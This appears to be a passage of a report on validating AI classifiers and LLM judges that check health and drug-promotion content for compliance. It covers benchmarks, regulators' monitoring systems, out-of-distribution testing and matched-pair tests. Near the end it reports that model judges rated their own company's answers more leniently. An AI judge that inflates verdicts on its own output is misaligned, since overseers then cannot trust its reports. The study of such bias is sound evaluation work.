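A form can also follow the rules and get the facts wrong. InformGen's forms met nearly all the rules, but in the 100-trial check their procedures sections stated only about 75% of the key facts correctly. A judge that compares a form only with FDA rules cannot detect that the form lists eight visits when the trial requires 12.

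These results are encouraging for rules that an organisation can write as a checklist. They are weaker evidence about regulatory judgment, because Wang and colleagues don't describe the annotators as regulatory specialists. All the forms also fell under one set of FDA rules, and none promoted a product.

### LRBTC, a quality-control system for drug companies

Mishra, Li and Girdhar (2026), in *Are Two LLMs Better Than One?*, present a system designed for the pharmaceutical industry. The developers work at Roche, Accenture and Involead and have applied for a patent. They named the system LRBTC after its five modules:

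- **Language** covers grammar, tone, clarity and consistency.
- **Regulatory and legal** covers guidelines, prohibited words and legal liability.
- **Brand and culture** covers the company's style and cultural sensitivities.
- **Technical** covers data, doses and citations.
- **Content structure** covers formatting, templates and references.

The system first narrows its rulebook by country, type of use and topic, which suits rules that vary between markets. Two models then check the text against the remaining rules. The "teacher", Gemini 2.5 Pro, is set to give consistent answers, while the "student", Gemini 2.5 Flash, is set to give more varied ones. The teacher re-examines the problems that either model reports, and a person settles any remaining conflicts.

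LRBTC's developers tested its regulatory compliance checks on AIReg-Bench, a set of 120 descriptions of AI systems that either follow or violate the EU's AI Act, and its language checks on consumers' health questions containing spelling and grammar mistakes. Neither dataset includes drug promotion, so the results don't show whether LRBTC can detect a claim that goes beyond an approved label.

On AIReg-Bench, LRBTC flagged 78 of 80 violations, or 97.5%, compared with 88.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro alone. However, LRBTC passed only 43.8% of the compliant cases. At the same error rates, it would catch 390 of the 400 violations in the running example but also flag about 5,400 compliant articles. Experts would read nearly 5,800 articles, of which only about 7% would be violations. This would save them roughly 40% of the reading, but ten violations would go unreviewed.

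Even these rates are uncertain. The published percentages imply about 134 test cases for LRBTC and about 150 for Gemini alone, rather than 120 for each, so the two systems may not have been tested on the same cases. Mishra and colleagues also credit human oversight for part of the improvement but don't report how many verdicts people changed. The results also depended on which models were paired. On 60 cases about one article of the Act, replacing the student model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced sensitivity from 95% to 64%.

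A model can agree closely with human graders on a compliance scale and still do poorly at yes-or-no compliance decisions. Of ten models that graded compliance on a scale, Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to the human graders, with a weighted kappa of 0.86. But when it had to choose between compliant and non-compliant, it labeled only about a third of the compliant cases as compliant.

### Deciding whether a text is an advertisement

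Many rules apply only to advertising, so a reviewer often has to decide first whether a text is an advertisement. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Legal Explanations for Regulatory Compliance in Social Media Influencer Marketing*, Gui, Bertaglia and colleagues (2025) tested this step on 1,143 Instagram posts by influencers registered in the Netherlands. The set contained 592 disclosed advertisements, 127 hidden ones and 424 ordinary posts. The researchers removed labels such as "#ad" and asked three small, inexpensive models to identify the advertisements and give legal reasons.

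The best F1 was 0.93, from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. But 63% of the posts were advertisements, so a program that flagged every post would have scored 0.77. A simple statistical model based on word frequencies scored 0.88.

The language models had a clearer advantage over the word-frequency model on 95 posts that the first two expert annotators had disagreed on or been unsure about. The language models' F1 fell by more than 10 points on these posts, while the word-frequency model's fell by more than 30. An organisation most needs a reviewer for doubtful posts, so it should look at this result separately from the overall score.

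Giving the models more legal detail didn't reliably improve their verdicts. Gui and colleagues tested three prompts: one with only the names of the relevant Dutch advertising codes, one with the full text, and one with the text and official explanations. GPT-5 nano's sensitivity fell from 91% with the names alone to 86% with the fullest prompt. They suggest that the models recognise promotional language from their training instead of applying the rules they are given. Such a model might not respond correctly when a rule changes.

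Explanations were, however, rated more helpful when the legal text was included. Two research assistants with legal training rated explanations for 60 posts, and the average helpfulness score rose from about 3.3 out of 5 with only the codes' names to between 4.1 and 4.4 with their text. The share of explanations with missing citations fell from around 80% to below 6%.

A senior legal scholar, also one of the paper's authors, was much less impressed after reviewing four explanations of two posts, all written with the fullest prompt. None worked systematically through the legal definition of advertising, and some discussed irrelevant articles. The paper compares the explanations to the work of a "rather poorly performing first-year law student".

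Four explanations, about 1% of the 360 that the two models wrote for those 60 posts, are too few to estimate an error rate. But they raise the possibility that less experienced reviewers give too much credit to an explanation that cites the right document. The assistants' ratings weren't very consistent either, with a chance-corrected agreement of only 0.37 on the posts they both annotated. An organisation that plans to show a classifier's reasons to a regulator should have a qualified lawyer check a larger sample.

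### Finding differences between regulators' rules

Using a classifier in several countries also requires someone to identify where the rules differ. In *RegDivergence-101*, Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could do this for the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA). They collected 101 pairs of requirements on the same topic. The agencies agreed in 42 pairs and diverged in 38, and in the other 21 only one agency had a requirement. For example, the FDA recommends 15 years of follow-up after gene therapy, while the EMA decides case by case.

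Claude Haiku 4.5 reached a macro F1 of 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.91). It scored somewhat lower at recognising when one agency was silent (0.78) than when both agreed (0.91). Silence is hard even for people to verify, because they have to search all the agency's guidance to establish that a rule doesn't exist.

The model had an easier task than a company's regulatory staff would have, because the researchers had already matched the requirements by topic. Finding the EMA rule that corresponds to an FDA rule is much of the staff's work. The benchmark also has no pairs on product labelling, the area closest to health claims.

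The two annotators were a solution architect and a product manager for AI products in the industry, and neither had formal regulatory credentials. Published comparisons by subject experts supplied 59 of the pairs, which gives the set some independent grounding. Wu and colleagues state that the benchmark isn't enough for deciding whether to deploy or buy an AI system. At most, it supports using a model to list possible differences for a specialist to check.

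### How regulators use automated monitoring

The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which enforces the British code, runs one of the largest monitoring systems. The system processed more than 60 million advertisements in 2025, according to the ASA's *Active Ad Monitoring system*. It collects them from social media, search engines and websites, and models select those that may break a rule. Each week, ASA experts receive a list of these advertisements with explanations of the possible problems. They decide whether to act, because in the ASA's view AI systems "cannot make the careful judgements required".

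In the weight-loss campaign, the system captured more than 95,000 advertisements from 44 pharmacies and clinics between February 2025 and January 2026, about 35,000 of them for weight-management services. After human review, CAP judged around 900 likely to break the rules. Its staff told advertisers to change or remove non-compliant advertisements. When one advertiser didn't respond, they referred it to the pharmacy regulator. The ASA has also published 18 formal rulings on these services since 2025, according to its *Protecting people from harmful ads for weight-loss medicines*.

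CAP's report doesn't include sensitivity or precision for this campaign, but the ASA published both for an earlier trial on alcohol advertising. In that trial, described in the ASA's *Pulse Report* (2025), a large language model assessed nearly 6,000 advertisements against the alcohol section of the code. Its prompt contained the rules, examples of past rulings and the principles that ASA experts apply. Experts then reviewed every flagged advertisement and a sample of those the model had passed.

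About 40% of the model's flags identified possible breaches, and it found about 65% of the advertisements with possible problems. It did well on definite rules but struggled with those that depend on context or interpretation. It correctly flagged the health claim "Gentle on the Waistline". The code doesn't allow weight-control claims for alcoholic drinks.

About 4% of the alcohol advertisements were likely or borderline breaches, which happens to match the running example. The table applies the ASA's two rates to the 10,000 articles:

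| | Running example | ASA's rates |
|---|---:|---:|
| Violations caught (of 400) | 360 | 260 |
| Violations missed | 40 | 140 |
| False alarms | 480 | 390 |
| Raw agreement | 94.8% | 94.7% |
| Kappa | 0.56 | 0.47 |

Raw agreement is almost identical, but a gate with the ASA's rates would let through 140 violations instead of 40. Catching 65% of violations is still worthwhile for the ASA, because without the model its staff would have found few of these advertisements, some of which had attracted no complaints. A publisher whose experts already read every article would be replacing a thorough check with one that misses about a third of the problems.

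The US FDA announced in 2025 that it was using AI to monitor and review drug advertising. Katten's *FDA’s AI-Powered Crackdown on Alleged Deceptive Drug Promotions* reports thousands of warning notices and about 100 cease-and-desist letters. According to Polsinelli's *FDA Takes Aim At Drug Ads* (2026), most went to compounding pharmacies, medical spas and telehealth companies, and many used template language. These counts don't show how accurate the AI is, because nobody outside the agency knows how many violations it missed or how many of its flags staff rejected.

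It is also less clear than in Britain how much people contribute to each FDA decision. FDA officials said publicly that the agency didn't use AI for enforcement or external communications. Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (2026) says officials later acknowledged using it in connection with enforcement letters about promotional material. Skadden advises companies to check such letters for signs that AI analysis shaped the conclusions without human review. The FDA doesn't appear to have published accuracy figures for these tools.

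The FDA demands more of companies, at least in manufacturing. National Law Review's *FDA Warns Against “Over-Reliance” on AI Pharmaceutical Manufacturing* (2026) quotes a senior official as saying that an expert from the company's quality unit must review and clear any AI output before anyone acts on it. That requirement doesn't cover advertising, but a company would be unwise to assume the FDA will accept a classifier's pass as a defence there.

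### Who supplied the reference labels

| Evidence | Texts | Source of the reference labels | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| InformGen | Consent forms for 100 trials | Annotators with no stated regulatory qualifications | The system's developers |
| LRBTC | Descriptions of AI systems | Labels from an existing benchmark | The system's developers, who have applied for a patent |
| Influencer posts | 1,143 Instagram posts | The influencers' own disclosures for 592 posts, and three experts in influencer advertising for the other 551 | Academics and a member of the Dutch advertising regulator |
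| RegDivergence-101 | 101 pairs of requirements | Two AI product specialists, with published comparisons for 59 pairs | The benchmark's developers |
| ASA alcohol trial | Nearly 6,000 advertisements | ASA experts | The ASA |

None of these tests compared a classifier with a medical, legal and regulatory committee on promotional health text. The compliance labels in MedGuard's benchmark, which physicians checked, don't provide that comparison either. This evidence therefore doesn't directly support a claim that a classifier matches such a committee.

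The ASA trial deserves the most weight because the regulator's staff judged real advertisements, violations were about as rare as in ordinary use, and the reviewers checked for violations the system had missed. The ASA also had an incentive to present its system favourably, so its reported sensitivity of 65% is more believable. That figure is an estimate, and the ASA expects newer models and better prompts to improve on it.

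Drug companies may already have the material for a better test. Their review committees keep submitted drafts, reviewers' comments and final decisions, so a company could run a classifier on old drafts and compare its flags with the committee's objections. The company would need to give the classifier the drug's label, references and country rules that applied at the time. It should also separate objections based on a rule from wording changes that a reviewer preferred, because otherwise those preferences would be counted as violations the classifier missed.

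## Testing the classifier on content it was not validated on

A validation result measures a classifier's performance on the texts in the validation sample. Suppose the organisation in the running example validated its classifier on English articles about common medicines, all written for patients by one model. A year later, the organisation may be publishing Spanish articles about gene therapy, written by a different model under revised rules. The classifier's 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity may not hold for these articles. Researchers call such content out-of-distribution, meaning that it differs from the validation set in topic, language, format, source, audience or applicable rules.

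### How a failing classifier can look like progress

Suppose the classifier's sensitivity falls to 60% on the new articles, while its specificity and the prevalence of violations stay the same. It now catches 240 of the 400 violations and misses 160, up from 40. It also flags 720 articles instead of 840, so the flag rate falls from 8.4% to 7.2%. The lower flag rate makes the content appear to have improved, although four times as many violations are getting through.

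Having experts check the flagged articles doesn't reveal the problem either. The table compares two explanations for the same figures, one in which the classifier is failing and a harmless one in which the generator has improved and the classifier works as well as before.

| | At validation | Classifier gets worse | Generator gets better |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Violations | 400 | 400 | 267 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 60% | 90% |
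| Articles flagged | 840 | 720 | 727 |
| Flags that are violations | 43% | 33% | 33% |
| Violations missed | 40 | 160 | 27 |

The two cases look the same to anyone who sees only the flags. The organisation can tell them apart only by testing the classifier on texts with known correct verdicts, or by having experts read some of the articles that passed.

Commercial filters can miss many violations in unfamiliar material while raising few false alarms. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested guardrails against one American university system's own rules, which concern education rather than health. Azure's content filter raised no false alarms but caught only 0.3% of violations. Amazon's Bedrock guardrail caught 59.5% and wrongly flagged 4.6% of acceptable texts, almost the same rates as the failing classifier above. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46%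 of harmful medical questions, again with almost no false alarms. Those were users' questions rather than articles, but a publisher relying on such a filter could likewise take the absence of a flag as a sign that an article is safe.

### How each kind of change causes errors

Overall sensitivity can fall even if the classifier still catches the same share of each type of violation. Suppose 320 of the 400 violations are false statements, of which the classifier catches 312, and the other 80 are missing warnings, of which it catches 48. If a new generator produces 200 of each, the classifier will catch about 195 false statements and 120 missing warnings. Its sensitivity drops from 90% to 79% because the mix of violations has changed.

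More often, the classifier relies on a surface cue, a feature that was common in violations in the training data but doesn't make content a violation. If most of the violations it learned from were about "detox" products, the word alone may trigger a flag. The classifier will then pass a false claim about a new product if the claim doesn't use the word, and flag a sound article that warns readers against detox diets.

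Studies of health misinformation show that classifiers can perform worse on topics missing from their training data. *Categorising Fine-to-Coarse Grained Misinformation* (2021) trained classifiers on tweets about some false COVID-19 claims and tested them on tweets about others. Performance was significantly lower than when the same claims appeared in both the training and test data. *The Surprising Performance of Simple Baselines for Misinformation Detection* (2021) found that models performed poorly on unrelated events and suggests that they may have overfitted to the topics in their training data.

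A classifier's high score on one dataset doesn't show that it will do as well on other content. *A Multi-Branch Feature Fusion Approach for Health Misinformation Detection and Propagation* (2026) describes a classifier that was 99% accurate on one COVID-19 dataset and 80% accurate on a monkeypox dataset. The paper links the near-perfect score to rumours that repeat the same templates, and cautions that the score doesn't guarantee similar results elsewhere.

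A classifier also needs to learn from compliant texts that look like violations. *Auditing and Robustifying COVID-19 Misinformation Datasets via Anticontent Sampling* (2023) uses comments from before the pandemic. Some promote fake cures for flu or tuberculosis, so they resemble COVID-19 misinformation but cannot be about COVID-19. Adding these comments to the training data may teach a classifier the difference, or it may confuse the classifier by giving similar texts opposite labels. For a health publisher, the equivalent is an article that quotes a false claim to correct it.

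Languages differ in number formats as well as vocabulary. German uses a decimal comma, so a classifier that ignores the comma in "2,5 mg" reads the dose as 25 mg. Medicines' names and approved uses also vary by country, so a judge without local guidelines, like those in the Rwandan study, may apply the wrong standards.

A classifier may make mistakes on content whose format or length differs from what it was validated on. In a dosing table, the drug, age group and dose are in separate cells, and a classifier validated on paragraphs may match them wrongly. If an article exceeds the classifier's input limit, software may cut off the end, where the warnings often are. The classifier could then flag a sound article for missing warnings, or pass one with a dangerous last paragraph.

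An automated check can wrongly flag more statements from a new generator even if that generator makes no more mistakes than the old one. In *From Structured Records to Patient Narratives*, Ayadi, Geissler and Schmidhuber (2026) had three models write summaries of menstrual health records. One check marked a statement as unsupported if it didn't follow from the patient's record. When the researchers let the models draw on a glossary of medical terms, the check started flagging correct definitions because they weren't in the record. It flagged significantly fewer statements once the glossary was accepted as a source.

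Another check in the same study looked for diagnoses that the record didn't support. Nearly all its flags were for explanations of fertility that mentioned pregnancy or ectopic pregnancy. After Ayadi and colleagues excluded both terms, it flagged at most 0.6% of the summaries in any group. But the revised check can't catch a summary that wrongly suggests an ectopic pregnancy. The researchers didn't validate any of their checks against clinicians' judgments.

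Switching from human-written to AI-written text is another change of source. According to *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models for Automated Detection*, earlier research on detecting health misinformation focused mainly on text written by people. Enriching the training data improved detection of both human- and AI-written misinformation.

A change of audience can alter the correct verdict, as with the British ban on advertising prescription medicines to the public. It can also mislead the classifier. *MedGuardBench* (2026), a different benchmark from the LingSante one of the same name, trained guardrails on invented patient profiles. The guardrails raised false alarms on real patients, partly because they had learned from the simple invented profiles to treat patient detail as a sign of risk. An article for people with kidney disease naturally mentions more illnesses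 and medicines than one for the general public, so a classifier that had learned this association would flag it more often.

When a regulator lowers a maximum dose, a fine-tuned classifier will keep passing content that gives the old one until developers retrain it. Developers can give a prompted judge the new text immediately, but the judge may misapply it. The German audit by Pakull and colleagues provides some evidence on this, although it tested fuller explanations of existing criteria rather than changed rules.

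### Six judges on German clinical text

Most published evidence on AI judges in medicine is based on English text. Pakull and colleagues tested six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with 24 to 235 billion parameters on four sets of German documents from a university hospital. For their decision-impact analysis, they chose one judge that agreed well with the experts for each of three answer formats.

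| Format | Texts | Effect of replacing the experts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Score for each criterion | 105 summaries of medical reports and 97 summaries of nursing records | 57.2% of ratings changed category (48.5% to 64.8%) |
| Choice between two texts | 35 pairs of discharge summaries, one written by a person and one by a model | 41.7% of winners changed (26.9% to 58.4%) |
| Error or no error | 710 sections of letters explaining a cancer board's findings to patients | 10% of major or critical errors missed (5% to 18%) |

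The patient letters are the closest match to health articles. Two oncologists checked each section, which counted as faulty if either found a major or critical error. The selected judge, a version of Qwen3 with 235 billion parameters, caught 90% of these errors. With the same type of prompt, MedGemma caught only 13%, even though it is the only one of the six models with extra medical training. A version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering caught 62%.

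The selected judge caught 90% of the sections with serious errors but also raised many false alarms. Its interval and its AC1 of 0.517 together suggest that roughly 90 sections contained serious errors and that the judge wrongly flagged about 200 others, nearly a third of the sound sections. By this rough calculation, a judge with these rates would flag about 3,100 compliant articles in the running example to catch the same 360 violations. The true miss rate may also be higher than 10%, because Pakull and colleagues chose the judge using the same data on which they measured its misses.

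The judges' scoring errors were systematic. The judge selected for scoring rated the report summaries as more accurate than the experts did, with a net overrating on 64% of them. It underrated the thoroughness of both the report and nursing summaries. It overrated the usefulness of the report summaries but underrated that of the nursing summaries, so a usefulness correction based on one document type would have worsened the scores for the other.

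When choosing between discharge summaries, the experts preferred the human-written one 85% of the time and the judge did so 66% of the time. An organisation that switches from human to AI writers could therefore see its scores rise without any improvement in quality. Reversing the order of the two texts also changed between 17% and 34% of the judges' votes, depending on the model.

Pakull and colleagues also report that, in the scoring format, judges diverged most from the experts where the experts were unanimous. This result depends on how they measured divergence. They compared the full spread of the experts' scores with the judge's. If every expert gives a text 5, a judge that gives it 4 has no overlap with them, but if the experts' scores range from 3 to 5, a 4 falls within that range. Measured as average distance from the experts' median, the judges' errors became slightly smaller as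 agreement among the experts increased. The finding still matters because an error on a unanimous verdict is hard to excuse.

Adding detailed rules to the prompt had mixed effects. When the researchers added the instructions used to train the experts, every model's average scoring error increased. They suggest that written definitions override the meaning a model already attaches to words such as "accurate", whereas worked examples refine it. For error detection, however, the rules raised the sensitivity of four models by 7.5 to 10.2 percentage points and lowered MedGemma's by 9.8. Worked examples raised one model's sensitivity by 16.7 points and lowered another's by 14.8. An organisation that updates a rule in its prompt should therefore retest the classifier on every rule, including those that haven't changed.

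The study covers one hospital, excludes the leading proprietary models, and uses compressed versions of some larger models. Some samples are small, especially the 35 pairs. Each format used different texts, so the poor results for comparisons could be due to the format or to the discharge summaries. The study had no matching English test, so it doesn't show how much of the disagreement was due to the language. The results are good evidence that a judge's performance on one kind of document is a poor guide to its performance on another, but the exact percentages don't apply to other models or to public health articles.

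### Training a judge for unfamiliar tasks

One possible remedy is to train a judge on a wide range of errors so that it learns to recognise faults in general. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025), in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*, tried this with a method called MedVAL, which needs no physician labels for training. GPT-4o wrote a clean version of each text and an altered one containing errors of a requested severity $\delta$, from 0 for no risk to 1 for high risk. It then graded both versions. If $c$ is the grade for the clean version and $d$ the grade for the altered one, the consistency score is

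$$1 - \frac{c^2 + (d-\delta)^2 + (d-c-\delta)^2}{6}$$

The score is 1 when the clean text gets a grade of 0 and the altered text gets the requested severity. The researchers trained other models on the 1,131 of 2,000 examples that scored at least 0.9. This threshold is fairly lenient. With severity levels of 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, an error requested at 0.67 but graded at 0.33 still scores 0.96 if the clean text is graded 0.

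The researchers tested the trained models on the 840 texts in MedVAL-Bench, which cover six tasks. The 12 physicians who assessed the texts didn't know which contained requested errors. Across five trained models, the average F1 for telling safe from unsafe texts rose from 66.2% to 82.8%. Most of the improvement came from one small model, Llama 3.2 3B, whose F1 rose from 15% to 81%. The other four gained about four points on average. Physicians considered about 56% of the texts unsafe, so a program that flagged everything would have had an F1 of about 72%.

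The F1 of GPT-4o, the best model, barely changed after training, going from 85.8% to 84.9%. Its specificity rose from 86% to 91%, but its sensitivity fell from 84% to 79%, which is a drawback for a release gate. GPT-4o also performed about as well as a single physician, within a margin the researchers considered negligible, but that test covered only 90 texts.

Aali and colleagues excluded three of the six tasks from the training data to see whether the training carried over to them. They report results by task only for the harder problem of choosing among four risk levels. The table shows those scores averaged over the five trained models.

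| Task | In the training data? | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Three familiar tasks | Yes | 35% | 47% |
| Simplifying radiology conclusions for patients | No, but a similar task was | 36% | 54% |
| Summarising conversations between doctors and patients | No | 40% | 54% |
| Translating hospital summaries into Spanish | No | 30% | 38% |

The models improved about as much on the unfamiliar tasks as on the familiar ones. The largest gain was on the task that most resembled something in the training data, and the smallest was on Spanish translation. The physicians agreed more closely on the translations than on any other task, so disagreement among them doesn't explain the low Spanish scores. Despite the average gains, GPT-4o Mini got worse at judging Spanish translations after training, and Qwen3-4B got worse at judging summaries of conversations.

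### Whether planted errors resemble natural ones

Most of the texts in MedVAL's test came from prompts that asked for errors. This gave the researchers enough faulty texts of each severity, which would take a lot of work to find in ordinary output. But as with LingSante MedGuard's constructed pairs, a classifier can score well on planted errors and still miss the errors a model makes without being asked to.

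Aali and colleagues offer several replies. Physicians helped design the errors, and about a quarter of the prompts didn't ask for any. Models often didn't follow their instructions, so the texts contained both requested and natural errors. The physicians graded what they read rather than what the prompt had asked for. The trained models also improved on tasks they hadn't seen.

The physicians' grading makes the labels trustworthy but doesn't ensure that the errors are typical. The results on new tasks don't show this either, because the researchers requested errors in the same way for every task, so the judges were already familiar with the method of producing them. Aali and colleagues acknowledge that separating the effect of the task from the effect of this method would take another study.

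Natural errors are also probably harder to spot. A model needs information about what is false to add an error on request, but it may have no such information when it makes a mistake unprompted, and the surrounding text will usually be consistent with the mistake. For example, if an article wrongly describes how a drug works, its dose, warnings and advice may be wrong in ways that match that description.

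Planted errors are more useful for finding a classifier's weaknesses than for estimating its sensitivity. A classifier that misses a planted tenfold overdose will probably miss a naturally occurring one too, but one that catches 98% of planted errors may not catch 98% of natural ones. An organisation should report the two detection rates separately and use only the natural errors to estimate how many violations the classifier will miss.

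### Whether judges abstain when they are unsure

Unfamiliar content would be less dangerous if the classifier abstained on difficult articles and sent them to an expert. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, tested whether language models abstain on difficult items in the 3,800-item German benchmark. Each item is a medical exam question with a missing term, which five models had filled in. The ten physicians and nine language models marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained if they lacked the expertise to decide. The physicians also rated each question's difficulty.

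The physicians' median abstention rate rose from 2.7% on the easiest group of questions to 13.7% on the hardest. Seven of the nine language models abstained on at most 0.51% of answers. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two that agreed most with the physicians, never abstained in 19,000 judgments each. Gemini 3 Flash's kappa with the physicians' consensus was 0.69, close to the 0.71 for a typical physician. But it disagreed with the consensus on about 12% of answers in the subset that all ten physicians had rated, and it flagged none of those disagreements for expert review.

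Two small models abstained more often, on 4.2% and 6.4% of answers. Neither model's abstention rate rose steadily with difficulty, and the two agreed least with the physicians. A classifier therefore needs to abstain on the cases it would otherwise get wrong, not just abstain often.

The physicians and models weren't compared on quite equal terms. The instructions allowed abstention only for a lack of medical expertise, and the prompt described each model as a medical expert. Asking the models to identify doubtful cases might have produced more abstentions. The physicians also rated difficulty themselves, so a question outside their field could lead to both an abstention and a "hard" rating. They agreed poorly on difficulty, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21, where 1 is perfect agreement. Short exam answers are also much simpler than health articles.

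Philipp and colleagues suggest measuring a classifier's risk against its coverage. Coverage is the share of texts on which the classifier gives a verdict, and risk is its error rate on those texts. Suppose the classifier in the running example abstains on 1,000 of the 10,000 articles, and experts review them. If it abstains at random, the experts will find about four of the 40 missed violations, and about 36 will remain. If 30 of the 40 are among those 1,000 articles, only ten will remain. The experts review 1,000 articles in both cases, so an abstention option is worth having only if a test shows that the classifier abstains on texts it is likely to get wrong.

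### Holding out topics, generators and periods

An organisation should hold out whole groups of articles for testing, such as all those on one topic or from one generator version. A random split puts every topic and generator in both the training and test sets, so it doesn't show how the classifier performs on new ones. Holding out groups requires a record of each article's topic, product, language, format, audience, generator version, date and applicable rules.

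Hold-out tests apply to prompted judges too. Developers may not train these judges, but they choose a prompt, examples and a pass mark by looking at results. They should not use the held-out articles to make those choices.

Each test should change only one thing. *Yesterday's News* (2024), a benchmark for misinformation detectors, tests topic and time separately. For its topic test, it reserves the smallest topics for testing, which together contain about 20% of the articles. For its time test, it uses only publishers that also appear in the training data, so unfamiliar publishers can't explain a fall in performance. Similarly, a health publisher can test the classifier on a new model's content by having the old and new models write articles from the same list of titles.

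The classifier also needs testing on formats and drug names it was not validated on. *Navigating the Kaleidoscope of COVID-19 Misinformation Using Deep Learning* (2021) used news articles and related tweets from four months, which allowed tests across both text length and time. *MedGuardBench* covers 87 medicines and uses separate ones for training and testing, so a guardrail can't succeed by memorizing that a particular drug was usually labeled unsafe.

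To test how well the classifier handles changes over time, the organisation can run it silently on new articles while experts continue to make the decisions. *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* reports a three-month test of this kind on 884 clinical notes. Performance was lower than on older records, which the researchers attributed to changes in documentation and case mix.

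The decline can also be small. *Temporal and cross-site validation of an AI system for self-harm detection* tested a system developed on emergency department notes from 2012 to 2017. At the same hospital, its sensitivity fell from 79% on the original test set to 76% over the next four years. Quarterly results dipped around the first half of 2020, which is not visible in the overall figure, so the organisation should examine results by period as well as in total.

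Hold-out groups are often too small to be conclusive. At a prevalence of 4%, a topic with 500 articles contains about 20 violations. A classifier that catches all 20 could still have a true miss rate of up to 14%. The organisation can combine several held-out topics to estimate overall sensitivity, and plant errors in each topic to look for specific weaknesses in the classifier.

### Testing matched pairs

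A matched pair is two versions of a text that differ only in one clinically important detail, which makes one compliant and the other a violation. Both have the same topic, length and style, so a classifier that relies on any of these will give them the same verdict.

| Detail changed | Compliant version | Violation |
|---|---|---|
| Time period | "Adults can take up to 4 g of paracetamol in 24 hours." | "Adults can take up to 4 g of paracetamol every six hours." |
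| Negation | "Do not take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor tells you to." | "You can take ibuprofen with warfarin." |
| Missing warning | An article on ibuprofen that mentions stomach bleeding | The same article without that sentence |
| Audience | A claim about Wegovy on a British page for doctors | The same claim on a British page for the public |

The classifier should get credit for a pair only if both verdicts are right. A classifier that flags everything gets half the individual texts right but none of the pairs. With 90% sensitivity, 95% specificity and independent errors, a classifier would get about 86% of pairs right. A much lower figure suggests that the classifier relies on features that both versions share.

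The organisation also needs pairs in which the wording changes but the correct verdict doesn't. It can rephrase a paragraph, translate it, turn a dosing table into sentences, or add harmless details about a patient. If the verdict changes within a pair, the classifier got one version wrong. A related test checks whether the classifier uses the context it receives. *MedGuardBench* removed patient profiles or swapped them between patients, and confirmed that its guardrails did better because they used patient information. A publisher could change the country or audience attached to an article and see whether the verdict changes when it should.

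As with any planted violation, experts should label both versions without knowing what the organisation changed. Developers shouldn't train the classifier on the test pairs. Once the pairs are reliably labelled, the organisation can include some in each week's articles and remove them before publication. If the classifier starts passing violations it used to catch, the organisation will have a warning that the flag rate can't provide.

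### Rechecking after a rule change

A random sample is a poor way to test a new rule. If the rule affects 100 of the 10,000 articles, a sample of 500 will include only about five of them. The organisation should search for the affected articles by product, claim, country and audience, and have experts relabel them under the new rule. It should keep the old labels, with the dates when each version of the rule applied.

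The organisation should then run the old and new versions of the classifier on the affected articles and on a sample of the others. Verdicts should change where the experts' labels changed and stay the same elsewhere. If the new version fails, developers can add training examples or, for a prompted judge, clarify the rule or add a worked example, and then rerun the full test. Until the classifier passes, experts should review every article that the new rule could affect.

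Articles already on the website need the same check. A classifier that runs only before publication won't recheck them, even if hundreds that originally passed now violate the new rule.

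## Errors that the generator and the classifiers share

Validation figures come from texts that nobody wrote or chose with the classifier in mind. If an organisation rewrites articles until they pass, or trains its generator to earn higher scores, the classifier's errors can become much more common among the published articles, even if the topics, language and rules all match the validation set.

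### Mistakes learned from the same sources

For years, pediatricians advised parents not to give peanut to children at high risk of allergy until age three. Current guidelines recommend introducing it in the first year. Both versions are widespread online. A generator that has learned the old advice will state it fluently and confidently, and a classifier trained on similar pages may pass it. Current models have probably learned the new advice because the reversal made headlines, but both the generator and the classifier could miss a less publicized change, such as a revised dose limit.

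A judge that has learned a wrong dose is likely to pass it every time, while one that merely overlooked the error may catch it on another reading. A judge from another company may also pass it every time. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 language models in which models agreed on wrong answers 60% of the time on some benchmarks.

Suppose that 30 of the 40 violations the classifier misses in the running example are false claims that both it and the generator learned. Experts who label the articles will find them. If an organisation uses another language model to write the reference labels to save money, that model may miss them because it could have learned the same claims. If it misses all 30, the organisation will count 370 violations instead of 400, and report that the classifier catches 97% of violations (360 of 370) instead of 90% (360 of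 400).

A judge depends less on what it has learned if it can compare the text with a current guideline or drug label. *JuryProbe* (2026) applies this idea to panels of judges that assess factual claims without a source. It estimates when the judges are likely to miss the same false claim and, in those cases, checks the claims they passed against evidence.

### Judges from the same provider

A model may also be lenient towards its own answers. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in each of 50 HealthBench conversations. An appropriate answer would acknowledge the gap, express uncertainty or ask a question, while an inappropriate one would give definite advice as if nothing were missing. Each model answered all 50 conversations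 and then judged all 200 answers.

GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own answers, while the other three judges approved 70% of them on average. GPT-5.5 also approved more answers overall than any other judge, and adjusting for this leniency reduces the gap from 16 points to about 11. Across the four models, judges gave higher ratings to answers from their own company's model (p = 0.04). This was the lowest p-value the test could have produced, because it compared the real pairing of judges and models with all 24 possible pairings. But with only one model per company, Afrasyab couldn't tell whether the judges favoured their own company's models or just a familiar style.

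The effect was large enough to move GPT-5.5 from third safest of the four models, when the other models judged it, to second safest, when it judged itself.

Two independent clinicians then labelled 50 of the answers without knowing which model had written them or how the judges had voted.

| Rater | Answers rated appropriate |
|---|---:|
| Stricter clinician | 52% |
| More lenient clinician | 70% |
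| Grok 4.3 | 66% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84% |

All four judges, each a model from a different company, were significantly more lenient than the stricter of the two clinicians, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. The judges unanimously approved 31 answers. The stricter clinician rejected eight of these, and the more lenient clinician rejected five.

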